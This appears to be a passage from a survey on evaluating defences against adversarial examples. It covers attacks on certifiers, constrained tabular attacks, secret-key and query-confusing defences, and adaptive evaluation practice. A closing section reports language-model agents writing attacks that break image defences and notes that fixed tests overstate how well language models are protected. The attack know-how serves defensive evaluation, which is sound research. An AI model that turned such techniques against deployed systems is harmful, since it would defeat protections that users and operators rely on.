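The result was different when an attacker chose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the usual 32-bit format stores numbers of that size only to the nearest sixteenth, so adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 returns zero. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of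 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of the certified images. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false, and the search could have missed others.

Murray's repair computes how far rounding could move the scores for any input within the radius, and requires the margin to exceed the usual threshold by that much. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss.

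## Restrictions on the attacker: access, secrecy and cost

Some claims of robustness depend on limiting what an attacker can access, know or spend. Such a limit protects a system only if it also constrains attackers outside the evaluation.

### Records that have to stay valid

An attacker who controls one sensor cannot change the readings of the others. This restriction protects the classifier less the more heavily it relies on the hijacked sensor. Suppose a linear classifier reads ten sensors, and one of them carries half of the total weight. Under an L∞ limit of ε, an attacker who controls only that sensor can shift the classifier's score half as far as one who controls all ten, whereas the scaling law for random subspaces predicts a tenth as far. The usual ε may not apply either, because a hijacked sensor can report any value in its range. If its reading can change by ten times ε, the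 attacker can shift the score five times as far as one who controls all ten sensors but can change each by at most ε.

Records about loans, patients or network traffic come with other limits. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort them into four kinds:

- The attacker cannot change certain features at all.
- Each feature has a lowest and a highest possible value.
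- Some features must be whole numbers or belong to a fixed list of categories.
- Some features depend on others. In a loan record, for instance, the monthly payment must match the amount, the interest rate and the term.

The perturbation set is then every δ that stays within the norm limit and leaves x + δ a valid record. The extra conditions can only shrink this set, so true robust accuracy stays the same or rises. But they also make the search harder, and a weak search can make a model look robust. Suppose an attack raises the loan amount and leaves the monthly payment unchanged. The altered record is invalid, so the attack has failed, and Simonetto's team counts the record as correctly classified. If an attack produces only invalid records, the measured robust accuracy will therefore equal the model's clean accuracy.

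The team compared attacks that handle the constraints in different ways:

- LowProFool, an older gradient attack, ignores the relationships between features.
- CPGD, a version of PGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken constraint.
- CAPGD, the team's own attack, also recalculates dependent features after every step.
- MOEVA uses no gradients and evolves a population of altered records.

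The table shows the accuracy (%) left by each attack on networks designed for tabular data. The last column combines CAPGD with MOEVA.

| Data and network | Unaltered | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Phishing links, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
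| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnet traffic, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CAPGD fooled the credit model on nearly every record while satisfying all the constraints, whereas CPGD never fooled it under the same constraints. CAPGD recalculates the dependent features, but this may explain only part of the improvement, since CAPGD also adapts its step size, uses momentum and makes a second attempt from a random starting point.

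The botnet data has 360 constraints, and no gradient attack made any progress against them. Raising ε had little effect, and adding gradient steps had none. A longer evolutionary search did much better. An RLN network's accuracy fell from 94.0% in the main test to below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the search iterations to 200, and to zero at 1,000. VIME's accuracy also fell to zero, while STG and TabTransformer stayed robust. Those two may rely on features that the attacker cannot change, which would be real protection, or a better search might break them.

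Adversarial training raised the credit model's accuracy under the combined attack from 0% to 63.0%. Some of the other gains are doubtful because the team measured accuracy only on the class attackers want to escape, such as phishing links or rejected loans. A model that labelled every link as phishing would score 100%. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on unaltered records was 99.5% and 98.4% on two datasets and 0.0% and 0.2% on the other two, so it probably gave almost every record within each dataset the same label. Its 91.8% accuracy under attack on phishing links is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

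Testers do not always have a list of the real constraints. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that mines constraints from example records and, where necessary, uses a logic solver to adjust altered records so that they satisfy them. It produced more valid adversarial examples with less effort than earlier attacks, including PGD and CPGD. But a mined rule can reflect a coincidence in the sample. If the sample happens to contain no large loans to people under 25, the tester's code may forbid that combination even though the bank would accept such an application. The model then looks safer than it is, because real attackers do not have to follow the rule.

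Tests of malware detectors can make a similar mistake with norm limits. A malicious program has to keep working, but its author can often append bytes that never run, and this can change the program's byte frequencies a lot. Limiting the change in those frequencies to a small ε would not reflect a restriction the author actually faces.

Weight-space classifiers also depend on an assumption about access. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* lets the attacker change the image but not the weights fitted to it, partly because a limit on changes to weights is hard to define. This is reasonable if the system does its own fitting. But if a service accepted networks that users had already fitted, an attacker could choose the weights directly and bypass any protection the fitting step gives.

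### Keys and hidden methods

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the whole method and lacks only a short key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Too many people build and use a method for it to stay secret, and replacing it is expensive. A key is easy to replace, and the defender can calculate how long guessing it would take from the number of possible values, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for a 64-bit key.

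LINAC, the fitted-network defence with a secret seed, appears to follow this principle, but Rusu and colleagues also assume the attacker cannot see the classifier's output. A public service has to show its output to users, so an attacker with an account could run a query attack on the real system without knowing the seed. Rusu and colleagues did not test this. They ran Square Attack only on other models and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to LINAC.

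LINAC's seed is also weaker than a good encryption key. A wrong encryption key should reveal nothing about the message, but wrong seeds still gave the classifier about 30% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A leaked seed would also take a lot of computation to replace. The classifier is trained on activations produced with one particular seed, so changing the seed means training a new classifier, which took Rusu's team 1,000 passes through the training data. Until the new classifier was in place, anyone with the old seed could run the real fitting step as part of a BPDA attack.

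A seed is also only as unpredictable as the process that produced it. Rusu's team took theirs from a standard random number generator started with the number 42, a common choice among programmers. This does no harm in published research, but if the owner of a live system did the same, an attacker could guess its key in a few tries.

The bypass attack broke Block Pixel Shuffle completely without guessing its key. The 16 pixels in each block can be arranged in about 2 × 10¹³ orders, but the classifier had learned to classify images shuffled into one of them, so its weights contained information about the secret order. A key gives no protection if the public parts of the system reveal enough to imitate the key's effect.

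### What an attack costs

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* presents the time an attack takes as a practical barrier. It reports that classifying a handwritten digit takes 1.5 seconds and attacking it takes 150. Both figures are multiples of the time for one fitting step, 0.015 seconds. A fit of 100 steps takes 1.5 seconds, and an attack with 100 iterations repeats the fit 100 times. The ratio of 100 is therefore the number of iterations, and an attack of that length would take at least 100 times as long as one classification for almost any model.

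The experiments used ten fitting steps, not 100, which implies 15 seconds per attack. The paper reports 9.8 seconds for the full attack, without specifying the dataset. The dataset may explain the difference, since a step took only 0.005 seconds with the smaller classifier for Fashion-MNIST, and the attack would take 5 seconds at that speed.

AutoAttack took 426.68 seconds in total. The times for its four parts are running totals, so subtracting each from the next gives the time for each part. The step counts below are AutoAttack's standard settings, and the last column assumes every part ran to the end.

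| Part | Time (s) | Steps or queries | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 10.15 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 84.04 | 900 | 0.09 |
| Targeted FAB | 121.61 | 900 | 0.14 |
| Square Attack | 210.88 | 5,000 | 0.04 |

On these assumptions, a step of AutoAttack takes about as long as a step of the full attack, and AutoAttack is slow because it takes so many steps. Square Attack only classifies images, so its 0.04 seconds per query is also an estimate of the normal classification time. An iteration of the full attack takes a little over twice as long, which is unsurprising because backpropagation usually takes longer than running a network forwards.

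These times are a bigger problem for testers than for attackers. At 427 seconds per image, running AutoAttack on 10,000 test images one at a time would take 49 days on the paper's graphics card, an RTX 2080. An attacker who needs to alter one image would wait seven minutes. The attacker could also use the truncated attack, which took 2.51 seconds and did more damage than the full attack.

The paper says the defender can slow attacks by adding fitting steps, and it calls the effect on ordinary users insignificant. But the extra steps slow classification in the same proportion. For 3D shapes, 500 steps at 0.02 seconds each already take ten seconds per shape.

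### Protection from hard problems

In cryptography, each extra bit in a key doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need but adds almost no work for the user. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could have the same advantage, so that adversarial examples exist but nobody has the computing power to find them. They proved this is possible for a specially constructed task, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

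Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature for a new message is infeasible without the private key. Garg's team starts with any classifier h that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits of its input x, and builds a new task from it:

1. For each input x, generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the private key.
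2. Attach the signature and the public key to x. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that it remains readable even if many of its bits change.
3. Have the classifier check the signature. If it is valid, the classifier returns h(x). Otherwise, it rejects the input.

An attacker who changes x needs a new signature for it. Forging one is infeasible, and replacing the public key with the attacker's own would take more bit changes than the limit allows. The classifier's error rate under attack is therefore almost the same as h's ordinary error rate.

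The adversarial examples still exist. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. Replacing the signature changes few bits because it is short. The altered input therefore stays within a limit slightly larger than the limit that was enough to fool h.

Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, must always give an answer. Garg and colleagues constructed a second task for this case, in which each input carries many copies of a signature that is valid for class 1 and invalid for class 0. The classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid signature. An attacker must forge a signature to change the answer from 0 to 1, and must spoil every copy to change it from 1 to 0, which exceeds the perturbation limit. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature for every input of class 0, which raises the error rate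 to one half.

Practical defences lack several features that make these constructions work. Photographs do not carry signatures that depend on their content. A camera could sign its pictures, but this would protect only against later tampering, not against a sticker placed on the traffic sign itself. Garg's classifiers contain no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing from a leak of their weights, whereas LINAC depends on a secret seed that the running system must hold.

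The largest difference is that Garg's classifiers come with a security proof. Anyone who efficiently found adversarial examples for them would also have found a way to forge signatures, a problem cryptographers have studied for decades. Breaking LINAC would not solve any such problem, so the evidence for its security is limited to the attacks people have tried on it. Garg's team left open whether a natural task such as image classification can be protected this way.

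They also proved a converse: if unlimited computing power gives attackers a real advantage over realistic attackers, then some problems in NP must be hard even in typical cases. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it includes finding an adversarial example because checking one only takes measuring the change and running the classifier. The result holds for any efficient classifier whose data is easy to sample, so a proof that a practical defence benefits from attackers' limited computing power would have to assume or establish that such hard problems exist.

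### Misleading the attacker's queries

Some defences mask the gradient on purpose. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, consider an attacker who can send images to an online classifier and see the probability it gives each class. Such an attacker usually tries to shrink the gap between the two highest probabilities, either by estimating the gap's gradient or by making random changes to the image and keeping those that narrow the gap.

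The defence leaves the classifier alone and alters the probabilities that it returns. If f̃ is the gap that the attacker sees, the defence looks for probabilities that

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

so that the attacker's apparent best direction differs as much as possible from the true one. The absolute changes to the probabilities should add up to no more than 0.5, and the top class always stays the same.

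With at most 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut the success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7% under an L∞ limit and from 87.8% to 4.2% under an L2 limit. The successful L∞ attacks needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. This suggests that most attacks either succeeded almost immediately or made no further progress. On an ImageNet transformer under the L∞ limit, an older defence called AAA did better, allowing 26.7% of attacks to succeed, compared with 33.8% for the new defence.

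Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the transformer. One averages ten outputs for each query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls and succeeded on 30.1%. Averaging is a poor test of this defence, because the defence has no randomness and returns the same output ten times. The averaging attack should do no better than plain Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images under the L∞ limit and 12.4% under the L2 limit. The researchers don't state which limit they used for the adaptive attacks, but 24.0% is plausible only for L∞. If so, both adaptive attacks were weaker than plain Square Attack, and the tests provide little evidence that the defence can withstand an attack designed for it.

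The theory also doesn't fully support the claim that the defence "provably slows" attacks that estimate gradients. The theorem gives an upper limit on how far such an attack can be from finishing after a given number of steps, and the defence raises that limit. This weakens the guarantee that the attack will succeed, but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. The argument also requires the true and apparent gradients to be more than 90° apart. The measured angles averaged only 25° to 28° on CIFAR-10, and ranged from about 25° to 84° on ImageNet. A small step that is 27° off course still makes 89% of the progress of a perfectly aimed one.

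The theorem establishes a minimum error rate for random search. If the gradients are θ degrees apart, the attacker misjudges a very small random step with probability θ/180, which is 15% at 27° and 28% at 50°.

The defence also makes the returned probabilities less useful to honest users. Keeping them useful is the reason to use this defence, since a service could stop score-based attacks completely by returning only the label. A total change of 0.5 can turn probabilities of 90% and 5% into 65% and 30%. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average change was 0.58, above the intended limit, and the largest was 1.25.

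The defence does not change the classifier's labels, so all the adversarial examples remain. An attack that uses only labels gets exactly the same results with the defence as without it. Javeri's team did not test such an attack, reasoning that label-only attacks are generally weaker and need more queries. But the label-only attack that Guo and colleagues improved with low-frequency patterns needed a median of about 1,000 queries per image, equal to the limit in Javeri's tests.

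## Designing and reporting an adaptive evaluation

By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence were testing it with adaptive attacks, which are built for one defence with full knowledge of how it works. Many of those tests were too weak. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences, including EMPIR and ME-Net, almost all of which had come with an adaptive test. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen while staying within the perturbation limits the designers had set.

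Defence designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr's team needed no new techniques. They read each defence's code, guessed which part was stopping the attacks, and used plain gradient descent wherever they could. They added complications only after a simpler attack had failed. A simple attack is also easier to fix, because fewer things can be wrong with it.

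One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations survive, so the loss consists of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The designers intended this to make gradients useless, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr's team plotted the loss, saw the plateaus, and replaced the gradient with an average slope estimated from 20,000 random nearby points. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves by itself.

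*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names only two kinds of defence that withstand adaptive tests, adversarial training and certified defences. Both have serious drawbacks.

### Eight steps for a restriction-based claim

An evaluator can test a claim that some restriction makes a classifier robust as follows:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and which system the score describes.
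2. Attack the classifier without the restriction.
3. Attack the restricted representation directly.
4. Attack the whole system through exact gradients, then through a substitute for the restricting step.
5. Run transfer and query attacks.
6. Optimise a loss that matches the system's decision rule.
7. Count an input as robust only if every attack on it fails.
8. Report the steps, restarts, random draws and computing time.

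Each step would have caught at least one false claim.

### The threat model and the baseline

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust the input or the network during classification, mostly with an optimisation loop. The designers of one defence, which corrects the network's internal activations, reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They had computed their attack on the classifier alone, arguing that gradients through the correction were too hard to obtain. On a reproduction of the defence, accuracy was 34.5% under that kind of attack and 5.6% under an attack that took the correction into account. A threat model in which the attacker knows the defence would have ruled out the original test.

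The threat model also has to state which system is being evaluated. If Kim's team had specified a deployed system that refits every image, their main result would have been the accuracies measured with refitting, not the near-zero accuracies measured on the stand-in.

Carlini and colleagues require that any secret the defender keeps be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. LINAC's seed does not meet this standard because it is not easy to replace.

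Attacking the classifier without its restriction tests whether the attack works, since a working attack should reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero. The attacks on the malware detector that rounds its features would have failed this test. If the classifier is already robust without the restriction, the same attack shows how much robustness the restriction adds. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for five of the defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested. It also gives how many times longer each defence takes to classify an image than the classifier alone.

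| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a neural ODE with stable end states | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Pushes the image towards the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Cleans the image using a perturbation detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Cleans the image until altered copies score alike | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
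| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The first three defences used adversarially trained classifiers, which provided all the robustness that remained. Four of the nine defences made their classifiers less robust.

### The representation and the gradient

To attack the representation used by a weight-space classifier, an evaluator changes the fitted weights directly, then checks that the image they produce stays within the pixel limit and is still misclassified after new weights are fitted to it. On 3D shapes, Shor's own weight-domain attack weakened the claim that flattening accuracy curves indicated robustness.

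An attacker can also aim for a particular representation by fitting a natural image from another class, then altering the original image until its fitted weights approach those of the other image. Tramèr's team used this idea, called feature matching, against several defences that try to detect adversarial examples. It gives the search a target that the classifier is known to label differently, although the attacker may not be able to reach that target within the perturbation limit.

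The next step is to attack the whole system, using exact gradients wherever they exist. The original evaluation of the generative cleaning method in the table's last row used BPDA with the identity function. Every step of the method was differentiable, so Croce's team computed the true gradient, averaged it over 200 random draws and cut accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%. Du and colleagues found an even larger gap for the purifier that takes 1,500 small steps.

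Exact gradients are not always better, as the tests of the Hyperprior compressor showed, so an evaluator also needs a substitute, and the choice of substitute matters. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried three substitutes against thermometer encoding. The identity function left 18.5% accuracy and a small trained network left 3.7%. For JPEG, they found the identity function best because their trained networks had overfitted to limited data. *Keep It Real* found the reverse for JPEG, which is a reason to try several substitutes rather than rely on a rule.

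When attacking the cleaning method that took 518 times as long as its classifier, Croce's team found it useful to average the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images in the loop, not just the last one. With 1,000 iterations, this attack produced the 3.7% in the table.

### Attacks from outside

The defence that pushes an image towards the predicted class shows why query attacks are needed. It makes the classifier more confident in the label it would have given anyway, so apart from rare numerical errors, the label doesn't change and every adversarial example still works. But the defence also flattens the loss, which stops PGD and also Square Attack, which relies on class scores. When Croce's team ran RayS, an attack that needs only the label, for 10,000 queries, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

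The designers tried label-only attacks themselves and measured 86.0% accuracy both with and without their defence. Accuracy on unaltered images was 88.0%, so the attacks barely worked even on the undefended classifier, and the comparison could not support any conclusion about the defence.

AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so an evaluator who runs it on a robust classifier and transfers the results to another model is mostly testing unaltered images. In this test, the neural ODE had 60.9% accuracy, which made it look more robust than the classifier it was built on. When Croce's team transferred the highest-loss perturbation for each image, whether or not it had fooled the first classifier, the neural ODE's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

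Even good transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr's team, so they can rarely refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

### A loss that matches the decision

Tramèr's team call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many losses lack this property. Suppose three networks classify an input by majority vote, and each network's margin is its highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct class. Margins of −1, −1 and 10 average 2.7, but the attack fails because two networks are still right. Margins of −5, 1 and 1 average −1, and the attack succeeds. An attack that maximises the average margin would therefore select the input that fails. The median margin is a consistent loss because it is positive exactly when at least two networks are wrong.

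*The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the class scores change. PGD tends to produce errors with abnormally high confidence, which drops sharply under noise. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. The detector can catch both, and the paper claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The paper's evaluation included an attack that averaged over the noise, but that attack still used the standard loss.

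Tramèr's team instead picked a natural image from another class and minimised the distance between its scores and those of the perturbed image. The detector then caught only 17% of attacks with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. When the team also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none.

### Counting and reporting failures

Let c(a, x) be 1 if the system still classifies input x correctly under attack a, and 0 if not. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting

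mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

which takes the best attack for each input. Many papers instead compute the accuracy under each attack and report the lowest. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, that method gives 50%, but the correct figure is zero.

In Shor's results on digits at 32/256, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 70.4% under the truncated attack and to 69.8% under the segmented attack. Judging from these separate figures, the share of images that withstood both attacks could be anywhere from 42.6% to 69.8%, assuming that images that were wrong at the start stayed wrong.

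*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* applies the worst-case rule to web pages that AI agents read. For each page, it takes the worst of three perturbations: one not adapted to the defence, one adaptive attack on the pixels and one adaptive attack restricted to smooth patterns. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% under the first perturbation alone and 8.3% under the worst of the three.

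When a defence is random, the worst result can also reflect luck, as in some tests of diffusion purifiers. The evaluator should therefore choose one final image per attack and classify each several times with new random draws. Frequent chance failures are still a problem, though. One of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the defence misclassified it.

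Finally, the measured accuracy depends on how much computation the attacker uses. The designers of one k-winners-take-all network reported 52.4% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which reduced it to 7.4%. An evaluator should therefore report the number of restarts as well as the name of the attack. For a weight-space classifier, the evaluator should also report the number of fitting steps, both in the attack and in the final scoring.

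### One evaluation from start to finish

The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which combines class scores from several layers and noisy resolutions, looked promising in 2024. It classified accurately, took little computation and needed no adversarial training. Its gradients also seemed meaningful, because an attack that started from a blank image and maximised the score for "cat", with no limit on perturbation size, produced cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, so the designers took it as partial evidence of robustness.

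Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and began with two existing tests. They first plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was covered in spikes, which would trap a gradient search. When they fixed the random draw, the surface became much smoother, though a large dip remained. Averaging over many draws also removed most of the large-scale roughness. Randomness was therefore one cause of the roughness, and averaging was a partial remedy.

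They then ran Zimmermann's test with planted adversarial examples. The original evaluation found them for only 60% of images, well below the 95% needed to pass, so the reported accuracy was untrustworthy regardless of how robust the defence actually was.

The tailored attack dealt with one obstacle at a time. The table shows accuracy (%) at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. Rows four to six each add to the attack in the row above.

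| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More draws, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Separate attack based on APGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Stronger of the last two attacks on each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

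The separate attack used the same transfer and averaging but began with three times the allowed perturbation and shrank it to the limit in stages, which let it search more widely at first. Combining the two attacks barely lowered accuracy, so they mostly failed on the same images. Those images may be hard to attack, or the two attacks may share a weakness.

Zhang's team also attacked images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack. A randomized classifier may classify such an image correctly on the next draw, so skipping it would distort the count.

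The first version of the attack contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit of 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel could have changed by up to k times that limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. In the corrected version, one program saves the perturbed images and a second, independent program scores them with the original defence. Anyone who claims to have broken a defence needs to check the saved images independently in this way.

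### How far a fixed suite can go

Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A fixed suite of attacks still gives every defence the same minimum test and prevents designers from choosing only attacks that fail. AutoAttack does this well for ordinary deterministic networks.

The *RobustBench* ranking excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. Its creators argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Weight-space classifiers are excluded because they run such a loop, so an AutoAttack score for one is only a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy.

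AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. It would have printed this warning for the ensemble with denoisers, where the drop was 1.6 points, but the warning helps only if someone then builds a better attack.

AutoAttack's mode for random models can greatly overestimate robustness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested a defence that applies random transformations to each image. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the defence kept more than 83% accuracy under AutoAttack's random mode, but only 6.3% under a tailored attack.

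Researchers sometimes use AutoAttack even on defences it doesn't suit, because it makes results comparable. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers and cites evidence that PGD with averaged gradients works better on them. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its purifier fairly with adversarial training. The comparison isn't fair if AutoAttack is nearly as strong as the best available attack on adversarially trained models but much weaker than the best available attack on purifiers.

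Yao and colleagues wrote a program that designs adaptive attacks, challenging the view that this needs an expert. The program first tries to make the network easier to attack by removing layers or replacing their backward passes. It then tries many combinations of attack algorithms, losses and settings on a few images, and tests the best ones on larger samples. An attack counts as successful only if it fools the original system.

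Of 24 models, the program beat AutoAttack by 3 to 51 percentage points on ten and roughly matched it on the other 14. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the two differed by less than a tenth of a point, which supports AutoAttack's reliability on such networks. The large gains came against defences with detectors, randomness or masked gradients.

The program's results also depended on its time limit. On a k-winners-take-all network at 4/255, it reduced accuracy to 63.6% with the standard limit of at most three seconds per image for each attack, and to 17.7% with 30 seconds. It can also only combine techniques already in its library. It reduced the accuracy of one detector-based defence to 3.1%, whereas Tramèr's team had reached 0% with a purpose-built attack. Yao and colleagues accept that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack, so the disagreement is mostly about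 how much of the remaining work a program can do.

### AI agents that write the attack

Language-model agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, without relying on a fixed library of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 came from real research code and 24 from a course that had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent had to return perturbed versions of 1,000 images. The attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its original value.

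With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent ran 31 of the 51 real defences, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with a single gradient step, and extended that to an iterative attack for 11. In one failed case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels. It was nonzero but unrelated to the classifier's errors. When a defence's gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix.

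In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching examples and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. Current models are far more capable, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

An agent's failure to break a defence is not evidence that the defence works. In the earlier tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, largely because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. A success is more informative, provided someone checks the images against the original system. The benchmark may use simplified versions or poor settings of some defences. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers could afford to run such an agent before publishing.

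*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests also often greatly overstate how well defences protect language models. In *Claudini*, AI agents devised attacks stronger than existing ones.
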